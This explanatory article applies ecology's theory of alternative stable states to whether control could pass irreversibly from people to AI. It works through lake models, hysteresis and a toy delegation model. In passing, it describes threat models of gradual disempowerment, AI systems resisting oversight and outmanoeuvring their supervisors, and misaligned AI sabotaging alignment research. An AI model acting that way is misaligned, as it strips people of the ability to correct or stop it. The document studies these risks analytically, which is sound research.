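# Human control and AI control as alternative stable states

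## What are alternative stable states, and how could the idea apply to control over AI?

Control over a society's decisions might pass from people to AI systems when some pressure, such as the savings firms and governments make by automating decisions, reaches a certain level. Control might then return only after the pressure has fallen to a much lower level, or it might not return at all. Since the late 1960s, ecologists have studied systems that behave this way, which they describe as having *alternative stable states*. These are two or more conditions that are possible under the same outside circumstances, each of which tends to maintain itself. The state a system is in depends on its history.

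Writers on AI risk often express the fear of irreversibly losing control without using the mathematics. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and security, describes an "irreversible entanglement" in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) quotes Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy, with a tipping point at which people lose control of society. In the theory of alternative stable states, a tipping point and an irreversible change are different. A lake can pass a tipping point and still recover once the pollution stops. Researchers can also use the theory to ask how far pollution would have to fall for the lake to recover.

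### A lake that turns from clear to murky

The standard teaching example is a shallow lake. In a clear lake, plants cover the bottom, where they hold down the sediment and take up nutrients. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and foraging fish stir up the mud. Fish also eat most of the tiny animals that graze on algae, because there are no plants to shelter them, and the algae bloom. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes both conditions as self-stabilising for these reasons. Lakes usually change from clear to murky because phosphorus enters from fertilised fields and waste water.

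Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, work with a one-line model of this:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is its rate of change. Phosphorus flows in at rate a. The lake loses it at rate bx, mostly through outflow and settling. The last term is the rate at which the lake bed releases phosphorus back into the water. This rate is close to zero when x is small, then rises steeply as x grows, then levels off. The units are scaled so that x = 1 is the level at which the bed releases phosphorus at half its maximum rate, and b measures the lake's losses relative to the strength of that recycling.

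The phosphorus level x is the *state variable*, a quantity that the system's own feedbacks change. The inflow a is the *driver*, an outside condition that the model takes as given and that changes slowly compared with x. Whether to treat something as a driver or a state variable is partly the modeller's choice. In an example from *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington, 2003), fishing pressure is a driver if boats go out regardless of how many fish are left, but a state variable if the fleet responds quickly to the stock. The same question will come up with AI, since the pressure to use it may grow as people come to rely on it.

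**Balance points.** A balance point is a value of x at which dx/dt is zero, so that inflow and recycling exactly match losses. Take a loss rate of b = 0.6 and an inflow of a = 0.1. Setting the equation to zero, multiplying through by 1 + x² and clearing the decimals gives

6x³ − 11x² + 6x − 1 = (3x − 1)(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0

so this lake has three balance points, at x = 1/3, x = 1/2 and x = 1. (These values, and the others worked out from the equation below, were not all published with the model; except where a named work supplies them, they are calculated for this reference.)

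A balance point is stable if phosphorus returns to it after a small disturbance. At x = 0.4, dx/dt is about −0.002, so phosphorus falls back towards 1/3. At x = 0.6, it is about +0.005, so phosphorus climbs towards 1. In general, a balance point is stable if the slope of the equation's right-hand side, −b + 2x/(1 + x²)², is negative there, and unstable if it is positive. The slope is −0.06 at 1/3, +0.04 at 1/2 and −0.10 at 1, so 1/3 and 1 are stable and 1/2 is unstable.

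The clear lake at 1/3 and the murky lake at 1 are both *stable states*, or attractors, because a lake in either state returns to it after a small disturbance. The lake is *bistable* because it has two stable states at the same inflow. The unstable point at 1/2 divides their *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points from which the lake ends up in one state or the other. If a storm washes in enough phosphorus to lift x from 0.33 to 0.55, the lake will turn murky and stay murky, even if the inflow is back at 0.1 the next day.

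Beisner and colleagues explain this with a ball on a landscape of valleys. Each valley is a basin, and the ball always rolls downhill. It can change valleys because something pushes it over the ridge, as the storm did, or because the landscape changes shape until the valley under the ball disappears. A slow driver changes the landscape in this way.

**Folds.** Raise the inflow gradually from 0.1. The clear state moves up from 1/3, the unstable point moves down from 1/2, and at some inflow they meet and both vanish. That is a *fold bifurcation*: a driver value at which a stable state meets an unstable one, so that the system has to go somewhere else. At a fold the slope is zero, which means b = 2x/(1 + x²)². With b = 0.6 this has two solutions, x ≈ 0.408 and x ≈ 0.788. Putting each back into a = bx − x²/(1 + x²) gives the inflows at the two folds, 0.1021 and 0.0897. (Mäler and colleagues print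 0.1021 and 0.0898.)

At an inflow just above 0.1021, the clear state no longer exists, and phosphorus rises from about 0.41 to about 1.02. Cutting the inflow back to 0.1 doesn't clear the lake, because the murky state exists there too. The lake clears only when the inflow drops below 0.0897, where the murky state disappears at its own fold. This gap between the value that causes a change and the value that reverses it is called *hysteresis*. The *loop width* is the percentage by which the driver must fall from the value that caused the change before the old state returns. For this lake it is (0.1021 − 0.0897)/0.1021, or 12%.

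The 12% cut is measured from the flip, and the cut needed is larger if the driver has risen past that point. Mäler and colleagues weigh what farmers gain from releasing phosphorus against what everyone loses from a dirty lake, and find that the best total inflow is 0.1, only about 2% short of the flip. They then suppose that two communities share the lake and each acts in its own interest. There are two outcomes in which neither community gains by changing its own inflow alone: a clear lake with a total inflow of 0.1012, and a murky one with a total inflow of 0.2108. Communities stuck in the murky outcome would have to bring the total below 0.0898, a cut of 57%, before they could let it rise to 0.1 again. In this case the "outside" driver is the sum of what several parties choose to do, and the flip changes which choices are in their interest.

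### Three kinds of lake

The loss rate b determines how hard it is to make a murky lake clear again. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) sorts murky lakes by their response to a cut in phosphorus inflow. A *reversible* lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut. A *hysteretic* lake needs an extreme cut for a period. An *irreversible* lake does not recover, however large the cut, unless people also intervene in some other way.

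Both dividing lines follow from the equation. Recycling increases with phosphorus at a rate of 2x/(1 + x²)², which peaks at 3√3/8, or about 0.65, when x = 1/√3. If b is greater than that, losses always grow faster than recycling, so each inflow has exactly one balance point and the lake has no alternative stable states. The other line comes from setting the inflow to zero. Apart from x = 0, the balance points then satisfy bx² − x + b = 0, which has real solutions only if b is at most 1/2. A lake with b below 0.5 can therefore stay murky on recycled phosphorus alone.

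The table gives the folds for five loss rates, calculated for this reference.

| Loss rate b | Kind of lake | Turns murky at inflow | Clears at inflow | Loop width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Reversible | no fold | no fold | none |
| 0.60 | Hysteretic | 0.102 | 0.090 | 12% |
| 0.52 | Hysteretic | 0.074 | 0.020 | 73% |
| 0.50 | Borderline | 0.067 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.40 | Irreversible | 0.042 | −0.110 | over 100% |

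When the loss rate b falls by only about an eighth, from 0.60 to 0.52, the loop width grows from 12% to 73%. Forecasting whether a real system could be brought back would therefore require a good estimate of b, and Mäler and colleagues warn that estimates of the lake parameters vary considerably between lakes.

In the last row, the lower fold sits at a negative inflow, which no lake can have. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021), a survey of this literature, explains irreversibility in the same way, as a return point that exists mathematically but can't be reached. With b = 0.4 and no inflow, the balance points are 0, 1/2 and 2, and a lake that has settled at 2 stays there. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques*, which uses a step-by-step version of the same model, defines the middle value as the critical phosphorus threshold. Once a clear lake's phosphorus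 rises above it, even stopping the inflow entirely is too late to keep the lake clear.

"Irreversible" here means only that lowering this one driver cannot restore the old state, though other changes may. Mäler and colleagues mention releasing certain fish, which changes the lake's fauna and therefore b. If that raised b from 0.4 to above 0.5, the murky state could no longer persist without inflow. Another option is to change the lake's state directly, which corresponds to pushing the ball. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports whole-lake experiments in which a drastic but temporary removal of fish returned murky lakes to a lasting clear state, provided nutrient levels were not too high.

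A sudden change does not by itself show that a system has two stable states. Scheffer and colleagues distinguish a response that is merely steep from one that folds back on itself. With b slightly above 0.65, a lake would darken sharply over a narrow range of inflows and clear again over the same range. Someone who only watched it darken could not tell it from a lake with a fold, because the two differ only when inflows fall again. In Lake Veluwe, a shallow Dutch lake, the bottom plants vanished as phosphorus rose in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and when phosphorus later fell they returned only at a much lower concentration. The detailed ecosystem model in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* has two stable states at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day, a loop width of 65% (calculated for this reference).

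### Saddles, and balance points that cross

Most models of people and AI have at least two state variables. When there are two, the border between two basins is a curve, called the *separatrix*, rather than a single point. The curve contains a *saddle*, a balance point that draws the system in along the curve and repels it in every other direction, much as a ball on a mountain pass can roll down into either valley. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) uses a model of this kind, in which the two variables are a person's skill and their reliance on AI. People who start on one side of the separatrix keep a high level of skill, while those who start on the other side lose it. In that model, more capable AI moves the curve, so a starting point that once led to lasting skill may now lead to its loss.

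A stable state can also be lost through a *transcritical bifurcation*, rather than a fold, when two balance points cross and exchange stability. The simplest example is a population that grows according to dx/dt = rx − x², which has balance points at x = 0 and x = r. Extinction (x = 0) is stable while r is negative, but once r is positive the population settles at x = r. The population doesn't jump at the crossing, because the new stable state starts where the old one was, and if r falls again the population retraces its path.

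The crossing can be more abrupt when there is a third balance point. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people can end up keeping their own abilities or depending on AI, and a saddle separates the two outcomes. As AI capability approaches 1, which is also the ceiling for human capability, the saddle meets the state in which people keep their abilities. That state stops being an attractor, leaving dependence as the only one. The effect of a bifurcation in any of these models therefore depends on both its type and the other states available at the same driver value.

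### Where the idea came from

In a 1969 passage that Beisner and colleagues quote, the ecologist Richard Lewontin points out that a community of species governed by nonlinear equations may have several stable points, so stability against small disturbances does not imply stability against large ones.

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, described field cases that seemed to fit the idea. Heavy fishing had depleted several valuable species in the North American Great Lakes, including Lake Erie herring and Lake Huron whitefish, and the stocks did not recover when the fishing eased. In the arid west of the United States, shrubs and trees had taken over cattle pasture. A 17-year grazing experiment indicated that once the trees were large and dense enough to use most of the moisture, the grass would not return unless someone removed the trees, even if the cattle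 were gone. Holling used these cases to separate two properties that people often confuse. *Stability* is how quickly a system returns to balance after a disturbance, and *resilience* is how much disturbance it can absorb before it becomes a different kind of system. The lake trout catch in Lake Michigan held steady at around six million pounds a year from 1898 to 1940, but the fish were nearly gone by the 1950s. In Holling's reading, fishing had been reducing the stock's resilience throughout those decades, until an invading parasite, the sea lamprey, caused the collapse.

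In Lewontin's version, the environment is fixed and the question is which of several states a community ends up in. Beisner and colleagues trace a different usage to Robert May in 1977, in which changes in the environment remove stable states. This usage introduced the slow driver, and nearly everything that follows about AI depends on that idea. In 2001 Scheffer and colleagues brought this work together in a review covering lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans. The review made the folded curve and its two thresholds familiar well outside mathematical ecology. Ecologists still dispute how often real ecosystems have alternative stable states, as *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* describes.

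The lake model suggests what to look for in control over AI, though its equation shouldn't be expected to describe a society. Alternative stable states require a state variable with feedbacks strong enough to hold it at either of two levels, and a driver that changes slowly enough to be treated as constant. In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) coupled a lake to simulated farmers, voters and managers. They present such models as closer to metaphors than to forecasting tools, useful for showing patterns of behaviour and focusing an argument.

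### Two regimes of control

To apply any of this to AI, one needs two candidate states. A provisional definition will do for now. In the *human-control* regime, people can still change or stop what AI systems do. In the *AI-control* regime, they cannot. (In AI safety research "AI control" often means something close to the opposite, namely techniques by which people keep untrustworthy AI systems in check.)

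The definition depends on what people are able to do, not on how much work AI does. A society could hand most of its decisions to AI and remain in the human-control regime, so long as it could take them back. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes control at the scale of humanity as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the worst case, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. By that standard, dependence or a temporary interruption of control is not enough.

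Losing influence is like a lake turning murky, and having no means of restoration is like the lake having b below 0.5. To keep these conditions separate, "cannot change or stop AI" has to mean "cannot under present conditions". If it meant "can never do so again", the AI-control regime would be irreversible by definition, and no model or evidence could show otherwise. The narrower meaning leaves open whether people could regain control under other conditions, and how different those would have to be.

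A society might move from human control to AI control by gradual replacement. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose influence step by step as machines become the more competitive choice in almost every social role, without any AI system seeking power. Or AI systems might resist oversight and outmanoeuvre the people and institutions meant to supervise them, perhaps quite suddenly. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for both routes, since its list of ways to lose control includes growing dependence on automation and automated AI research that outruns its safeguards.

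In the ball-and-landscape picture, gradual replacement looks like a slow change in the landscape, and a sudden seizure of control looks like a push over the ridge. The comparison is loose, but it matters for recovery. If a rising driver caused the change, lowering the driver far enough might undo it. After a push, restoring the previous day's conditions would achieve nothing, since the driver may never have moved.

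*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that the gradual accounts assume AI systems advance and take over decisions without people challenging them along the way. In terms of alternative stable states, such a challenge is a restoring feedback, like the plants that keep a lake clear. If people reliably push back as their influence shrinks, the human-control regime has a wide basin and may have no fold within any realistic range of the driver. If pushing back gets harder as people hand over more decisions, the basin narrows.

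The models published in 2026 each cover only part of the problem. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* and *The enrichment paradox* track human skill and reliance on AI, so they are relevant to gradual replacement, but neither has a state variable for AI systems that resist correction. A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour comes closer to representing that resistance.

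## What could hold each regime in place, and when does that produce a fold?

If human control and AI control are alternative stable states, something has to maintain each of them, as plants maintain a clear lake. Writers on AI have proposed several feedbacks that might do this, most of which would maintain AI control. Whether those feedbacks would produce two stable states and a fold depends on how steeply people's ability to take decisions back declines as AI makes more of them.

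### What could keep AI in control

The simplest feedback comes from lost practice. People who stop making a kind of decision get worse at making it, so they find it harder to take the decision back, and more such decisions stay with AI. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Collins (2026) points to in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, describes the first part of this feedback. When a machine does the routine work and leaves the exceptions to a human operator, the operator gets little practice for those exceptions. People can also start losing skills before AI has taken over anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people and institutions ceasing to invest in skills they expect AI to make worthless.

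Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on a feedback that runs through institutions. People influence the economy and the state partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because both depend on their labour. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and a ruler who orders a crackdown needs soldiers and officials willing to carry it out. The paper compares a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals and so depends little on its taxpayers. Losing this influence is, by itself, only an effect of AI. It becomes a feedback if people who have lost influence can no longer insist on rules that would keep them needed, so that the next round of replacement by AI meets less resistance.

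Losses in one part of society could also speed up losses in another. *Position*, the 2025 conference version of the paper, gives the example of a public that tries to use state power and cultural attitudes to protect people's place in the economy. Companies that profit from replacing people then use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more people and make more profit. This coupling would make recovery harder. Voters could use the state to repair the labour market if only the labour market had shifted to AI control, but they would have no intact system to work from if the economy, culture and the state had all shifted.

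Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a feedback within government itself. Information systems that compete for attention promote whatever is most alarming today. Governments respond by moving money and staff from prevention to visible crises, and the experts who could foresee slower problems leave or get reassigned. A government with fewer experts hands more decisions to AI, which weakens its own judgement further. Sahoo writes this as an equation for C, the capacity of human institutions to contest what AI recommends:

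next year's C = C × (1 − δD − α)

D is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and it rises as C falls. The erosion rate δ is 8% a year. The disuse rate α is 9% a year and applies only when the capacity goes unused. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes 15 to 20 years for capacity to fall too low for recovery to be feasible, or 8 to 50 years under other assumed rates.

In Sahoo's printed equation, people's capacity can fall or stay level but cannot rise, because the bracket is never greater than 1. As long as AI makes some lasting share of decisions, capacity declines towards zero from every starting point. This contradicts Sahoo's description of the system as bistable, with people keeping delegation in check if their initial capacity is high and losing everything if it is low. A second stable state would need a term that rebuilds capacity, for instance through hiring or training.

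The evidence for the rates is also thin. One source for δ is an experiment in which, Sahoo reports, people's accuracy at correcting AI fell by 10–15% *per month*. The paper converts this to 10–15% per year, but a monthly loss of that size compounds to 72–86% over a year. Sahoo's historical test uses the US federal budget, where inflation-adjusted spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. AI was not running the budget in those years, so the figures can support only the first link in the chain, that crises crowd out prevention.

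The capacity to take decisions back may be low before large-scale delegation begins if voters already struggle to follow public affairs, news media chase attention, and governments respond mainly to the well-off. Both accounts instead treat human decline as something that AI causes in institutions that were working tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection in a footnote, saying that they do not regard present systems as just or as fully serving people, only as aligned with human interests to some degree that AI could reduce. The objection matters more in a bistable system than in Sahoo's printed equation, where a poor start only makes the end come sooner. A poor start in a bistable system could put society in the other basin, where policies that would have preserved human control from a better start would not work.

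### What could keep people in control

Some of the feedbacks that favour people are the ones above in reverse. People who do a job themselves are better at noticing a machine's errors. Collins cites a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris in which operators who had been "out of the loop" had more trouble detecting errors and stepping in than people who did the same task by hand. If practised people catch AI's errors, their employers have a reason to keep them on the job, which keeps them practised. This loop can weaken while a person is still nominally in charge. In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, which Collins also cites, people with an imperfect decision aid did worse than people without one.

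Public resistance would instead act as a *negative feedback*, which counters a disturbance, whereas a *positive feedback* amplifies it. For example, the more decisions AI takes over, the more alarmed voters might become, and their alarm might lead to laws that return some of those decisions to people. *Why do we need social singularity?* faults *Gradual Disempowerment* for including only positive feedbacks, and lists political mobilisation and reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. It also lists countermobilisation, since those who gain from AI can organise too. The paper does not estimate how strong any of these would be, so it shows that the gradual accounts are incomplete but not that human control would survive.

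Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the same paper, gives economic reasons to expect that resistance would succeed. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax away more than half of them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders could coordinate to stop a change that threatened all of them, and a gradual loss of influence would give them time to understand what was happening. Davidson thinks these forces become much weaker if AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. If AI is not misaligned, Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people. Davidson guesses that a world in which everyone loses influence even though AI is technically aligned is about ten times less likely than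 extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

That distinction exposes a gap in the provisional definition of the two regimes. If a dozen executives and officials could still switch off every AI system, some people would be in control, but most of the population might have no more say than under AI control. Ownership and formal office might therefore keep a few people in control, while voting and the need for labour no longer give control to everyone else.

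Davidson also suggests a feedback that could maintain either outcome. AI systems that were aligned enough would do useful research on alignment, so their successors would be better aligned and do better research. Systems below that level would make little progress and might sabotage the work. Davidson describes the two outcomes as basins of attraction, but the notes contain no equation for locating the boundary between them.

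### Why a feedback may not be enough

A system with self-reinforcing loops on both sides does not necessarily have two stable states. Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) explain why in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*. They define a feedback loop as a chain of effects that starts at one variable, passes through at least one other, and returns to the first. The sign of the loop is the product of the signs of its effects, so two negative effects make a positive loop. If AI's growing share of decisions reduces people's ability to take them back (skill fade), and that ability reduces AI's share (human checking), the two effects form a single loop that amplifies any change in either direction.

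A theorem that Thomas conjectured and Soulé proved in 2003 makes a positive loop necessary for two stable states. If a model of this general kind has two or more balance points, leaving aside some degenerate cases, it must contain a positive loop somewhere. A model without one can be ruled out as an example of bistability straight away. The converse fails, and Paige and colleagues show this with two competing species:

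dN₁/dt = N₁(1 − N₁ − kN₂) + m

and the same equation with N₁ and N₂ exchanged. The N's are population sizes, k is how strongly each species harms the other, and m is a small inflow of migrants. Each species suppresses the other, so the model has a positive loop for any k above zero. With k = 2 and m = 0.1, the populations settle at 0.89 and 0.11, with the early leader on top. With k = 0.5 and the same migration, both settle at 0.75 wherever they start. (Paige and colleagues report the two cases; the population sizes are calculated for this reference.) The signs of all the effects are the same in both cases, and only their strength differs.

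Migration also affects how many stable states there are. Paige and colleagues find that when competition is strong, enough migration into one population leaves only one. A species that keeps arriving from elsewhere can't be shut out completely, however badly it does locally.

For switches inside cells, *Ultrasensitive response motifs* gives two general requirements for bistability: a positive or double-negative feedback loop, and a steep response in at least one arm of that loop. A response is steep when a modest change in input produces a much larger proportional change in output. To apply this to control over AI, one would need to know how steeply people's ability to take decisions back falls as AI's share rises.

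### A small model of handing over and taking back

The following model and all the numbers calculated from it are illustrations made for this reference. Neither the model's form nor its parameters are based on data. Published models of skill and reliance on AI are more detailed, but a simpler one shows more clearly where a fold comes from.

Let x be the *delegation share*, the fraction of a defined set of decisions that AI makes without a person effectively deciding them. People hold the remaining 1 − x. Each year, a fraction c of the decisions that people still hold passes to AI. People take back AI-held decisions at a rate of r times their *take-back capacity*, the ability of people and institutions to resume decisions that AI now makes. The balance between the two flows depends only on the ratio c/r, so this ratio is the driver. A high c/r means that the pressure to hand decisions over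 is strong, that getting them back is hard, or both.

Suppose first that take-back capacity declines in proportion to the share that people still hold, so that it equals 1 − x:

dx/dt = c(1 − x) − rx(1 − x) = (1 − x)(c − rx)

This model contains the positive loop described above, since more delegation means less capacity to undo it. The balance points are x = c/r and x = 1. As long as c is less than r, the first is stable and the second is unstable. AI ends up with 30% of decisions when c/r is 0.3 and 90% when it is 0.9. At c/r = 1 the two balance points cross in a transcritical bifurcation, and above that AI ends up with all the decisions. There is no fold or hysteresis, so if c/r falls again, the delegation share comes back down along the same path, provided that people have kept at least a small share of the decisions.

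The same equation, written in terms of the human share u = 1 − x, is du/dt = ru(1 − u) − cu. This is the standard model of an epidemic in which a disease passes from one person to another at rate r and people recover at rate c. Here, human decision-making spreads in place of the disease. *The physics of higher-order interactions in complex systems* (2021), a review, reports a mathematical proof that this kind of one-to-one contagion cannot be bistable, while contagion that also depends on groups can be.

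Now suppose that taking a decision back needs two things at once. An office that wants to resume judging benefit claims needs a caseworker who still knows how to judge them. It also needs an institution that people still run, with records they can read and managers who can act on what the caseworker decides. If each of these is available in proportion to 1 − x, and the availability of one is independent of the other, both are available in proportion to (1 − x)². The equation becomes

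dx/dt = c(1 − x) − rx(1 − x)² = (1 − x)[c − rx(1 − x)]

Setting the square bracket to zero gives x(1 − x) = c/r. The left side has a maximum of 0.25, at x = 0.5. When c/r is below 0.25, the equation has two solutions, the lower one stable and the upper one unstable. When c/r reaches 0.25, they meet at a fold. The point x = 1 is stable for every c above zero, because the take-back term shrinks faster than the handover term as people's share approaches zero.

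With c/r at 0.24, for example, AI holds a steady 40% of decisions, and the share returns there after small disturbances. A shock that lifted it above 60% would send it to 100%. If c/r rises to 0.26, the share goes to 100% without any shock. Cutting c/r afterwards would not bring any decisions back, even if people stopped handing them over altogether, because take-back capacity would be zero. This case corresponds to the borderline lake with b = 0.50, whose loop width is 100%.

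Network researchers have found the same contrast in models of how behaviour spreads. In *Simplicial models of social contagion* (Iacopini and colleagues, 2018), people can pick up a behaviour either from one contact or from exposure to several members of a group at once. Adding the group route made a gradual transition abrupt and created a bistable range, in which the behaviour could either persist or die out. The review *Dynamics on higher-order networks* (2022) describes a related model in which the strength of contagion depends on an exponent. The transition is gradual when the exponent is 1 or less, and abrupt with a bistable range when it is above 1.

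### What a small reserve does

A capacity of exactly zero is an extreme assumption. Some of the ability to take decisions back may not depend on how many decisions people currently make. A hospital can keep a group of doctors who work without AI, and a court can keep the staff and legal power to overrule an automated agency. Sahoo's proposal for "decoupled capacity streams" would protect the budgets of some institutions from being raided in a crisis, with changes only by supermajority. In the model, such things amount to a reserve h that stays the same whatever x is:

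dx/dt = c(1 − x) − rx[(1 − x)² + h]

When people hold every decision, take-back capacity is 1 + h, and when they hold none it is h. A value of h = 0.01 therefore means that people keep about 1% of their original capacity even after AI has taken over completely. Setting dx/dt to zero and dividing by r(1 − x) gives the balance points:

c/r = x(1 − x) + hx/(1 − x)

A fold occurs where the right-hand side stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse, as x increases. Its slope is 1 − 2x + h/(1 − x)². In terms of the human share u = 1 − x, the slope is zero when

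h = u²(1 − 2u)

This expression is zero at u = 0 and at u = 1/2, and it peaks between them at u = 1/3, where it equals 1/27, or about 0.037. Any positive h below 1/27 gives two solutions and so two folds. At 1/27 the folds merge, and above it there are none.

| Reserve h | AI takes over at c/r | AI's share jumps from | Control returns at c/r | AI's share drops from | Loop width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
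| 0 | 0.250 | 50% to 100% | no return | no drop | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.251 | 50% to 99.6% | 0.061 | 97% to 7% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 0.260 | 52% to 96% | 0.179 | 89% to 23% | 31% |
| 0.03 | 0.285 | 59% to 82% | 0.277 | 76% to 48% | 3% |
| above 0.037 | no fold | no jump | no fold | no drop | none |

The reserve does little to prevent the takeover. A 1% reserve raises the takeover threshold only from 0.250 to 0.260. It does much more for the return, because the return threshold is close to 2√h when h is small, so the first small amount of reserve helps most. With a reserve of just 0.1%, people could reverse an otherwise irreversible change by cutting c/r by about three quarters. Since the takeover thresholds in the first three rows are almost identical, someone watching AI's share rise towards 50% would have great difficulty telling which of those rows they were in.

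When h is above 1/27, control can still shift quickly. If h is 0.05, AI's share rises from 34% to 78% as c/r rises from 0.25 to 0.35. When c/r falls again, the share drops back over the same range, as in the lakes that darken steeply but have no fold.

The reserve has close relatives in published models, including the migrants in Paige and colleagues' example. In the epidemic version of the equation, it corresponds to people who catch the disease without meeting anyone infected. *Critical behaviors in contagion dynamics* (2017) analyses spontaneous changes of this sort alongside changes that need several active neighbours. It finds a *cusp*, the point at which two folds merge and disappear, as they do here at h = 1/27. *Switch-like Behavior in the Heme Receptor for Vibrio Vulnificus* models a bacterium that switches on genes for importing heme, a source of iron. The genes always "leak" a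 little, which means that the cell makes some of the receptor even while the switch is off. Bistability disappears when the leakage exceeds about 0.025, and with no leakage at all the switch can't turn on, however much heme is available. The bacterium needs a few receptors already in place to detect that more would be useful. People might likewise need some working capacity in order to notice that they could take a decision back. (The closeness of 0.025 to 1/27 is a coincidence, since the two models use different units.)

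### How much rests on the exponent

The square in (1 − x)² is an assumption, and the main results depend on it. For a general exponent n, take-back capacity is (1 − x)ⁿ + h. With no reserve, any n above 1 gives a fold, at x = 1/n. The reserve needed to remove the fold is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ⁺¹. Both results follow from the same steps as before.

| Exponent n | With no reserve, AI takes over at c/r | AI's share at that point | Reserve that removes the fold |
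|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no fold | no jump | none needed |
| 1.5 | 0.385 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 50% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.148 | 33% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.105 | 25% | 7.8% |

The pattern agrees with *Network resilience* (2020), which reports that raising a similar exponent in a standard ecosystem model moves the two thresholds further apart.

There are arguments for several values of n. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on threats that weaken their victims' ability to respond, separates three capacities: working out what is wrong, acting on it, and getting people to act together. If taking decisions back needed all three, and each shrank independently in proportion to the human share of decisions, n would be 3. The essay also argues that the point of no return usually comes well before a victim is powerless. In the model, it comes when AI holds only a third of decisions.

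There are also reasons to expect a lower exponent. The practised caseworker and the manager who can put her decision into effect may work in the same office, so where one survives the other usually does too. If the two always go together, capacity falls as 1 − x and the fold disappears. The fold also disappears if one capacity can substitute for another, for instance if a working court can compel an agency to retrain its staff. Whether human capacities are complements or substitutes is partly an empirical question, which researchers could study in organisations that have tried to bring automated or outsourced work back in-house. Kulveit and colleagues list thresholds of this kind among the open questions.

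Nobody has measured h either, and a measurement in one field might be a poor guide to its value in another. An airline whose pilots regularly fly by hand may have a substantial reserve, while a bank whose lending staff left ten years ago may have almost none. It would also be hard to tell how much of an apparent reserve people could actually use. A law that lets a minister overrule an automated system adds nothing to h if nobody in the ministry can judge when to do so.

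The model also treats h as constant, although unused skills tend to fade. If a reserve started at 0.01 and shrank by 9% a year, the rate Sahoo assumes for institutional capacity in disuse, it would fall to 0.001 after about 24 years. A society that had gone over to AI control early in that period could at first have reversed the change by cutting c/r by 31% from its value at the takeover. By the end of the period, it would need a cut of about 76%, even if nothing else had changed.

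## Which quantity could be the state variable?

In the small model above, the state variable is the delegation share, mainly because that keeps the algebra short. It is less clear whether this choice would work for a real society.

Phosphorus works as the state variable in the lake model because people can measure it, the lake's own recycling changes its level, and that level shows whether the lake is clear or murky. A state variable for control over AI should meet the same three criteria. Four quantities are worth testing against them: the delegation share, take-back capacity, the human share of the groups that can settle a decision, and the share of AI labour that does not cooperate with people.

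### The delegation share

The most detailed figures come from software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the share was above 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's stock-market filing. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn. The same article cites a wider survey in which respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

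These figures overstate the delegation share, which counts only what AI does without a person effectively deciding it. Google's engineers approve the code, and Anthropic's engineers direct and review it. But they may not be able to review it closely, since each engineer's daily output in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to the filing.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An automated classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.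 The delegation share is therefore about 30% if one counts planning decisions and about 80% if one counts execution decisions.

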